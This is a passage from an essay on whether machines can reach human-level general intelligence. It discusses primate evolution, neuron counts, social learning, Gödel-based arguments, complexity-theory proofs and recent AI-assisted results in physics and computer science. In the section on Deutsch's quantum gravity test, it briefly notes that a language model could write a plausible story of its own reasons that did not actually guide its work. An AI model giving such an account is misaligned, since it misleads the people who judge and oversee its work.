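The total is about 140 megabytes, or a fifth of the human genome. This is far more than the first estimate, but it greatly overstates the difference that matters for thought. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats, which a shorter description could capture. About half of the single-letter changes happened in the chimpanzees' ancestors rather than ours, and most changes on either side have little or no effect. The 2005 comparison found that a typical protein differs between the species by only two amino acids, and that 29% of proteins are identical.

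Selection also had limited time. Six million years is about 240,000 generations, so at Kimura's rate of one bit per generation, selection could have added only 30 kilobytes to our ancestors' design since the split. MacKay's higher rate would allow far more. Deutsch believes that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals could already create explanations. If so, that ability didn't require later genetic changes, and the relevant difference is even smaller.

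A small genetic change can have a large effect on the brain. The gene *ARHGAP11B* arose in our ancestors after they split from chimpanzees, as a partial copy of an older gene. Marta Florio and colleagues (2016) traced its effect on the cells that produce neurons to a single changed letter in its DNA. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) added the gene to marmoset fetuses, and their cortex grew larger and more folded.

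The genetic difference is therefore small, but that does not make it easy to reproduce. It consists of changes to an ape, and engineers have no ape design to change. Even a short answer could be hard to find by brute force, since 1,000 bits have far too many possible combinations to test them all.

An adult mind also contains information that didn't come from genes. Genes act inside a cell that already has the machinery to read them, and the growing brain then learns from its body and surroundings. A child who never encounters a language, for example, doesn't learn one. Deutsch could answer that chimpanzees raised by people still don't become scientists, so some genetic difference must be necessary. That's true, but the difference need not contain all the information required to produce human thought. It may only have allowed our ancestors to start accumulating knowledge that isn't stored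 in genes.

### A larger brain of the same kind

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel sees much more continuity between humans and other primates. She developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, then counting the nuclei in small samples. With it, Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) found an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the 93 billion or so they had expected in a primate brain of that weight. The human brain is therefore about what we would get by enlarging another primate's.

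Primates pack their neurons unusually tightly. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, so by Herculano-Houzel's estimate, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. A large primate brain consequently holds far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size. Within the brain, she thinks that the number in the cerebral cortex matters most for intelligence:

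| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimated) | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014), using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than humans have. If the estimate is right, a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-level thought. Neuron counts also don't measure how the neurons connect, so a brain of ordinary primate proportions could be running a new kind of program, as Deutsch would expect.

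If Herculano-Houzel's view is right, a machine with the abilities of an ape should need no new principle to reach human-level intelligence. Engineers could enlarge the design that already worked, and might need only about three times as many neurons. Building the ape-level machine would be no easier, and nobody has yet built one with all the abilities of a chimpanzee. The view also leaves open why people have achieved much more than three times as much as chimpanzees.

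### Learning from other people

One solution to the puzzle is that people are far better than apes at learning from each other, but not much better at working things out alone. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested this idea on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose this age because the children could already talk a little but had not learned to read or been to school.

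Every participant took the same tests over several days. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. For example, participants had to track a reward hidden under one of several moving cups or choose a tool that would work. The social tests covered learning a solution by watching someone, communicating, and understanding what someone else wanted or was looking at.

| | Physical tests passed | Social tests passed |
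|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led in both columns. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, which develop early and let children learn a culture, and that children acquire the rest of their mental advantage through that culture.

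The comparison may exaggerate the social difference. The primatologists Frans de Waal and Christophe Boesch objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent in the room, while the apes usually watched through a barrier. The children had already learned a great deal from two and a half years among talking adults, so their lead was not purely genetic. The equal scores on the physical tests are hard to interpret too, because many of the chimpanzees were grown or nearly grown, while the children's reasoning still had many years to improve.

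Even a modest advantage in social learning could have enormous effects over many generations. Suppose each generation invents an amount *a* of new knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. Its total knowledge then levels off at

*a* / (1 − *r*)

A difference of degree between individuals can become something like a difference in kind between societies. If each generation passes on half of what it knows, the total never exceeds twice what one generation invents. If each passes on 99%, the total approaches 100 times what one generation invents, even though individuals are no more inventive. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012) also found, in more detailed simulations, that accurate copying did more than inventiveness to make culture accumulate.

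This is the most encouraging of these views for engineers. If much of human intelligence lies in culture, people had already done a large part of the work before AI research began, and a machine can learn from what they wrote down, as language models do. Engineers still have to build a machine that learns well from others, and the training of language models differs greatly from childhood.

Deutsch agrees with Herrmann's group that the ability to learn from others was the crucial change, but disagrees about what that ability consists of. He thinks it depends on a general power to create explanations, whereas they describe a set of social skills that could have developed gradually from those of apes.

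### Language and the single mutation

Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky look for the difference in grammar. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they trace human language to one operation, called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. Merge can combine "the" and "apples" into "the apples", add "ate" to make "ate the apples", and continue without limit. They argue that nobody could have half of such an operation. They propose that a slight rewiring of the brain, probably from a single mutation, gave Merge to one individual some time in the past 200,000 years or so. In their account, people first used Merge to think and only later to communicate.

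Critics dispute both the date and the logic. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson (2013) reviewed the genetic and archaeological evidence and concluded that Neanderthals probably had language too, which would put its origin at least half a million years ago. Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx (2019) replied that even if Merge is mathematically indivisible, the brain mechanisms behind it could have evolved in several steps.

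Bart de Boer and colleagues (2020) then calculated how likely the single mutation was. A mutation with a huge benefit is more likely to spread once it exists, but not by enough to make up for how rare such mutations are. They found that several mutations with moderate benefits were the most probable route in a population like that of our ancestors. Their calculation does not rule out a single mutation, but it removes one of the reasons for believing in it. There is little direct evidence either way, because grammar and thought don't leave fossils.

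If Chomsky is right, the change would be a candidate for the one hard step that may have occurred since our ancestors split from chimpanzees. It would not be a serious obstacle for engineers, because Merge can be written in a few lines of code. But that code would be of little use without concepts to combine. Our ancestors already had such concepts when they acquired Merge, so most of the engineering problem would lie in abilities that we share with apes.

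### The quantum gravity test

In September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him that the model had general intelligence, as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports. Altman was at an event in Berlin, and Deutsch joined live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*.

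A theory of quantum gravity would combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The story matters to Deutsch as much as the theory. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". A program that solved quantum gravity because someone told it to would therefore pass only half the test.

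Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things. This is a good objection if general intelligence means competence in nearly every domain people can master. The story is also easy to fake, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not they influenced its work, so judges would need records of what the model had tried. But if a model trained as models are now did pass, Deutsch would have to give up his claim that nobody can program creativity before understanding it.

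Fourteen months later, in November 2026, Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed a serious candidate for a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. Physicists usually describe gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, but their calculations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran starts instead from null cones, the surfaces that light traces through space-time. He solves part of Einstein's equations on two intersecting cones and turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones. Because gravity focuses light, some results stay finite even where the usual approximation gives infinity. He also argues that a region of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole.

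Chandrasekaran credits several of the calculations and proofs to a "back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months. The collaboration used about 400 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and OpenAI provided the computing. He is a physicist at Stanford and also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

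Other physicists soon found serious gaps in the proof. Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, argues that Chandrasekaran has not established that the number of states is finite. The proof sets a limit on a "clock", which measures how far light rays travel across the region. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni shows that quantum fluctuations push the lowest possible reading above any limit as the description becomes finer, so no states fit below it. Subtracting the fluctuations avoids this, but under his assumptions, infinitely many states then fit below the limit. He leaves open whether the full theory has the same problem.

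In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) says the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. Of the 21 obstacles, the agents found that the paper solved a minor one, sidestepped seven, relied on assumptions to get past six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' work, but he makes several of the same criticisms. For example, he points out that the argument for recovering general relativity at large scales relies on a mathematical operator that the paper never constructs.

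*AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (2026), an article in China's 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), reports a less negative opinion from the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who sees some progress in the paper but doubts it would have attracted so much attention before the rise of AI. Chandrasekaran has not yet done the important calculation of how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other, and he does not know whether his principles lead to a single theory or several with different predictions.

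The paper does not pass Deutsch's test, because it does not solve quantum gravity, and because a physicist worked on it with the model throughout and tells the story in his own name. Deutsch does not appear to have commented on the paper publicly.

AI models are already much better at physics problems that people choose for them. The theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected research problems with no published solutions, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026, the best models solved about 60% of the problems collected by then. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. Deutsch could accept that result without changing his mind, because physicists had already decided which questions were worth asking.

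## Do logic or complexity theory put human thought out of a machine's reach?

No known result in logic or complexity theory shows that human thought is beyond the reach of machines. Two well-known arguments for such a limit each depend on an assumption that nobody has justified. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose assume that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be free of contradictions, and van Rooij and colleagues assume, in effect, that human behaviour could follow almost any pattern.

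### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules, exact enough for a computer to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statement about numbers. He found a way to write "this system does not prove this statement" as a statement about numbers. If the system proved that statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, which is the opposite of what the statement says. A consistent system therefore does not prove the statement, so the statement is true.

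Penrose prefers a version about computations that never stop. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and anyone can see why. Suppose that a procedure *A* checks for such cases and is never wrong. Given a program and an input, *A* stops only when it has shown that the program will run forever on that input. We can number all the programs that take one input. One of them, program *k*, takes a number *n* and runs *A* on program *n* with input *n*.

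If program *k* stopped when run on its own number, *A* would have established that program *k* runs forever on input *k*, which would be false. Since *A* is never wrong, program *k* does run forever on input *k*. We have therefore worked out something that *A* can't establish.

Lucas used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that a machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that a certain mathematician can establish.
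2. Machines follow definite rules, so this output matches what some formal system can prove.
3. The mathematician reasons consistently, so the system is consistent.
4. The machine therefore cannot produce the system's Gödel statement.
5. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot.

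Adding the missing statement to the machine as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel statement. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and it still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) includes it among the reasons to doubt that the mind is a computer.

### Whether mathematicians know that they are consistent

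The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that the fifth step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. The machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. People are confident of this for the short lists of axioms in textbooks. But a system that reproduced everything a mathematician can do might have billions of rules, and nobody could tell from reading them whether they would ever lead to a contradiction.

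The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas had shown at most that if we are machines, we cannot know which machines we are. Gödel himself, in a 1951 lecture, concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first option but did not think his theorem proved it.

Mathematicians may also be wrong about their own consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be pure logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Another logician found a contradiction in the first edition of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940). Lucas anticipated this objection and regarded such errors as slips, not as people's settled way of reasoning. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves everything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, but people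 don't believe everything, and they withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction.

A machine, like a person, can make mistakes and correct them. Its circuits may follow exact rules while its statements include mistakes, just as a badly programmed calculator gives wrong answers without breaking any law of electronics. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can establish without ever making a mistake. Alan Turing made this point in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

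Penrose replied that individual errors don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that he is concerned with what they could establish beyond doubt in principle. This replaces real mathematicians with ideal ones, and it is no easier to know that the ideal ones are consistent. The logician Solomon Feferman found several technical errors in the account of Gödel's theorem in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose accepted corrections but maintained that his main argument survived. This shows that an expert can feel certain and be mistaken, though a supporter could also cite it as an example of mathematicians correcting their errors.

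### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require inspecting the machine's rules. Suppose that I am a machine, *F*, and that I know my mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that whatever I establish is true. Then everything *F* establishes is true, and so is everything that follows from adding the statement "I am *F*". Call this enlarged system *F*′. Because I know that *F*′ is sound, I can see that its Gödel statement is true. But *F*′ contains everything I can establish on the supposition that I am *F*, and it cannot establish its own Gödel statement. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*.

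David Chalmers, reviewing the book in 1995, found this argument more interesting than the first, but he blamed the contradiction on the assumption that a reasoner can know its own beliefs are sound. Suppose I know that mine are, and I consider the statement "I will never believe this statement". If I believed it, it would be false, so since my beliefs are sound, I will never believe it. It is therefore true. But I have just worked that out, so now I believe it. Chalmers showed that a formal version of this contradiction follows from a few plausible rules about belief, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. We should therefore give up the claim to know our own soundness, and Penrose's argument fails without it.

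Penrose answered in 1996 that such paradoxes come from allowing beliefs about every subject, including belief itself. He needs people to be sound only about statements that a particular computation never stops. "I will never believe this statement" belongs to that class only if the believer is a computer, so the paradox arises only for machines, as he wants. But he still needs mathematicians to know with certainty that they would never be wrong about any statement in the class. Someone who thinks this is only very likely can accept that they are a machine without contradicting themselves.

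### If Penrose is right about the brain

Penrose concludes that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He looks for this process in a future theory of quantum gravity, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, while neurons take about 10<sup>−3</sup> seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues replied with an estimate of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, still shorter than a neuron takes to fire.

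Even if Penrose is right, the brain evolved to use this process without anyone understanding it, so people might be able to build a device that uses it without understanding it either. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose accepts that someone could build an intelligent device if it used the same physics as the brain and was not controlled by a computer. His view is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty, under which engineers can use any method. But it would defeat their argument from evolutionary algorithms, because a search that runs on a computer can only find things that a computer can do.

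A search through physical devices would not have that restriction. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical chip, testing each candidate on it until the chip could distinguish a low tone from a high one. Some parts of the final circuit had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. The search had apparently exploited electrical effects that a designer would normally ignore. A computer could simulate these effects, so the experiment doesn't support Penrose's theory, but it shows that selection can use physical processes that nobody specified in advance.

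In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose also argued from evolution that the mind is not a program. He could not see how natural selection would produce programs able to judge whether other programs are valid, since the slightest mutation usually makes a program useless. This is true of most ordinary code, but much less true of a neural network's parameters. Populations in Avida also evolved working logic functions through mutations to their code, though these functions were far simpler than the programs Penrose had in mind.

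The ability in dispute is also a small part of general intelligence. Mathematicians hardly ever need the Gödel statement of the system they work in. A machine that could never be certain of its own consistency could still do nearly everything else they do.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a kind of computation. They argue that the right program may exist but would take far too long to find.

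Their argument uses complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. Theorists call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in that many steps, even if finding one takes more. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would make every problem in NP tractable. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different. If they are, no NP-hard problem is tractable.

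The theorem concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example is a situation, written as a string of *n* bits, paired with something that a person did in it. Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows. They contain no errors, and any learning method is permitted, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* of limited length that satisfies

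Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a random situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours that a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is the amount by which the program's success rate has to exceed that chance. This amount can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of them human-like, and situations are 100 bits long (*n* = 100). Random choice succeeds 25% of the time. If ε(*n*) is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

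To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues relate it to a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length predicts it with a probability above

1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>

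where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and *n* is 10,000, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most one part in 2<sup>100</sup>. Telling perfection from guesswork sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours. They could run it many times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best. If that program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, almost certainly none does. This would be a tractable solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no such solution exists, Dr Ingenia cannot have a tractable learning method.

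Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately, however impressive it looks. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a tractable way to build and combine the pieces would also be a tractable way to build the whole. In 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest restated the conclusion, saying that the Sun will die out before anyone creates general intelligence by machine learning.

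### Arbitrary data and human data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses no facts about people. Every step still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then imply that no tractable method can learn to label those photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

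Guerzhoy traces the mistake to a change in where the examples come from. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a problem in which the examples come from human beings, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can imitate quickly, and requires the learning method to work for all such sources. They have therefore proved that no tractable method can learn everything, which theorists had known in essence since the 1980s. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour. It can fail on other sources, such as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable.

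Restricting the sources to those a computer can imitate quickly makes little difference, because that still allows endless patterns that no human would produce. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning method can be built to suit such regularities, as the networks that learned ImageNet suited the structure of natural images. The No Free Lunch theorem likewise doesn't rule out success for a search that suits its landscape.

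Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because Dr Ingenia has perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy's criticism also undermines this claim. Those advantages make the problem easier, but requiring success on every kind of data makes it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues have not shown which change matters more.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns. With pen and paper, for instance, a person can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps on the paper. If the examples leave out the steps and the key, nobody could predict the result, but failing to guess a secret key has little to do with lacking human intelligence. He doesn't claim to have proved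 that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

His criticism later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. The 2026 restatement by van Rooij and Guest still presents the theorem as established and adds no account of the human data that would close the gap.

Children are further evidence against the broad conclusion, because they learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. No learner could do that if human behaviour were as patternless as the worst cases in the proof. Evolution has prepared children's brains for the task, so engineers may need to supply something equivalent, but the theorem doesn't address what a learner has to start with.

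Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but that can be true of an excellent system. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible situations, and a program that is right in 99.9% of them is still wrong in about 10<sup>27</sup>. A machine also need not behave like a person to have general intelligence. A program that finds a proof no human would have thought of has solved the problem, even though it fails to match human behaviour.

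### Would the theorem rule out evolution?

On a strict reading, the theorem does not apply to evolution, because natural selection had no examples of human behaviour to learn from. But van Rooij and colleagues conclude more broadly that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable, and they allow Dr Ingenia to produce the AI by any means. If they are right, we need to explain how evolution produced human cognition.

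One possible explanation is that evolution had far more time than engineers do, but extra time is almost no help against exponential growth. If a problem of *n* bits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations, the largest known AI training run could have solved one of 88 bits, and all the animal brains in history, at Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> operations, could have solved one of 136 bits. Even a black-and-white picture of 12 by 12 dots takes 144 bits. A problem that really grew at this rate would have been beyond evolution almost as surely as it is beyond engineers. The main text of the 2024 paper contains no estimate of what evolution's time could achieve, but it cites earlier research by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues (2020), who are consistent in treating intractability as a constraint on evolution as well as on thinking.

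Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing creatures with human language is intractable unless P equals NP, then anyone who believes physical processes alone produced us must accept either that P equals NP or that evolution was exponentially lucky. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the usual view that P does not equal NP than to believe in such luck.

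He dismisses luck too quickly, because under the Self-Sampling Assumption our existence is no evidence against luck. He also leaves out a third possibility, that the problem is intractable in general but the case evolution faced took a feasible amount of computation. This is possible because intractability concerns how the required computation grows as problems get larger.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had no target. Dr Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, while natural selection could have produced any sort of creature and happened to produce us, just as somebody usually wins a lottery even though each player is unlikely to. But engineers who want general intelligence don't have to reproduce human behaviour either. If the theorem covers only attempts to copy people, it doesn't apply to evolution or to those engineers. If it covers general intelligence of every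 kind, it makes our own existence hard to explain.

The essay *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* warns against the opposite mistake of inferring from evolution's success that a problem is easy in general. Proteins are chains that fold into particular shapes, and predicting the shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard in simplified models. Many proteins in living things still fold quickly and reliably because selection removed those that didn't. According to the essay, deep learning predicts their shapes well partly because evolution had already narrowed the problem.

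This is a good point about proteins, and it probably applies to human behaviour too. A language that children could not learn would have died out with its first speakers, so the surviving languages are learnable. An engineer who learns from people therefore faces the narrowed problem, not the general one. But the essay goes too far when it describes evolution as having unlimited resources.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

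The standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". Testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> trials. Cleverer methods had replaced the 2 with a smaller number, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant *k* greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*kn*</sup> steps.

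In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's cost is a power of *n* and the number of conditions, multiplied by

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

where *O* hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough problems the cost falls below 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for any constant *c*. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents. Both algorithms also count how many combinations satisfy the conditions.

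The result leaves P versus NP open, because the new cost still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. It therefore also leaves the AI-by-Learning theorem as it was, since the proof needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no tractable solution. What it weakens is the step from "NP-hard" to "astronomically expensive". Many people took that step because they presumed that NP-hard problems take exponential time, and the standard example of one does not. Costs can grow faster than every fixed power of *n* and still be far below exponential:

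| Cost | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *n*<sup>3</sup> (tractable) | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup> (intractable) | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> (exponential) | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>301</sup> |

A laptop could perform the 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations in the middle row in less than a minute. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that scaling up to situations of human complexity must consume astronomical resources. Even if their theorem applied to human data, they would have to show how fast the required resources grow and how large the relevant situations are, because NP-hardness alone doesn't establish either.

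The refutation does not make NP-hard problems easy. Fortnow notes that the algorithm does not speed up the search for the shortest route through *n* cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithm for it still takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The new algorithm has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the fastest version searches exhaustively whenever there are fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a problem large enough to benefit. A theorem about how running time grows can therefore be true but irrelevant to every problem anyone will ever face, and this applies to proofs of difficulty as well as to fast algorithms.

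It also illustrates how little evidence supports some beliefs about how hard problems are. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions in the near future. He named a stronger version of the hypothesis, which has now been disproved too. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with him, gives two reasons to believe that P and NP differ, though he calls neither a proof. The first is that many people have failed to find a tractable method for an NP-hard problem. The second, which he finds more compelling, is that a single success would make every problem in NP tractable.

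The belief that P ≠ NP has since gained some support. Gasarch reports in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart about how hard polynomials are to compute. That result doesn't imply P ≠ NP.

People often solve NP-hard problems in practice. Programs for 3-SAT and related problems can handle industrial problems with huge numbers of variables because those problems have structure that the worst cases lack. Fortnow expects that the new algorithm will never beat the method these programs use.

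Finding proofs is another example. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P equals NP would win all seven of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes, because a tractable method for NP would also find any proof that was not too long. AI models have since found proofs of famous conjectures without any such method, so the theorems that mathematicians care about are evidently not the worst cases.

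## Is the human mind too complex or too bound to its situation to be modelled?

The human mind is probably too complex to predict in detail, but nobody has shown that building a mind requires being able to predict it. Some who see an insurmountable barrier argue from the mathematics of complex systems, and others from how living beings deal with their situations.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

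Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. In outline, Landgrebe and Smith reason as follows:

1. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that predicts a complex system well enough to reproduce its behaviour on a computer.
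3. The only way to engineer general intelligence is to reproduce the human brain and nervous system in software, and that takes such a model.
4. General intelligence in a machine is therefore impossible.

They use "impossible" to mean never, and they extend the claim to the intelligence of crows. They think faster computers would not help, because a computer can only carry out a model, and the models are missing. They are materialists, so they think minds obey the laws of physics. They see the obstacle as mathematical and compare it with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

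They use "complex" in a technical sense. A machine with thousands of parts may be merely complicated if equations capture its behaviour, and they call such a machine a "logic system". The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, picks out seven features that they ascribe to complex systems:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolving | The system gains and loses parts, and new kinds of part can appear. |
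| Dependent on its elements | Each kind of part interacts in its own way, as the molecules in a cell do. |
| Overlaid forces | Several of the basic forces of physics act at once. |
| Non-ergodic | Averages over many cases do not show what one case will do over time. |
| Driven | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. |
| Context-dependent | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing. |
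| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. |

Brains are hard to model. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that they still cannot model its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith note that the standard textbook of neuroscience has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. This is weaker evidence, because other textbooks cover mathematical neuroscience. Simon notes that researchers still dispute how much chaos a healthy brain contains, so the brain may not have all seven features.

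### Why past data might not be enough

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely mainly on non-ergodicity, which they illustrate with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, losing about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players have raised the average to about 130 times the starting sum, while a typical player has about 0.5% of their money left.

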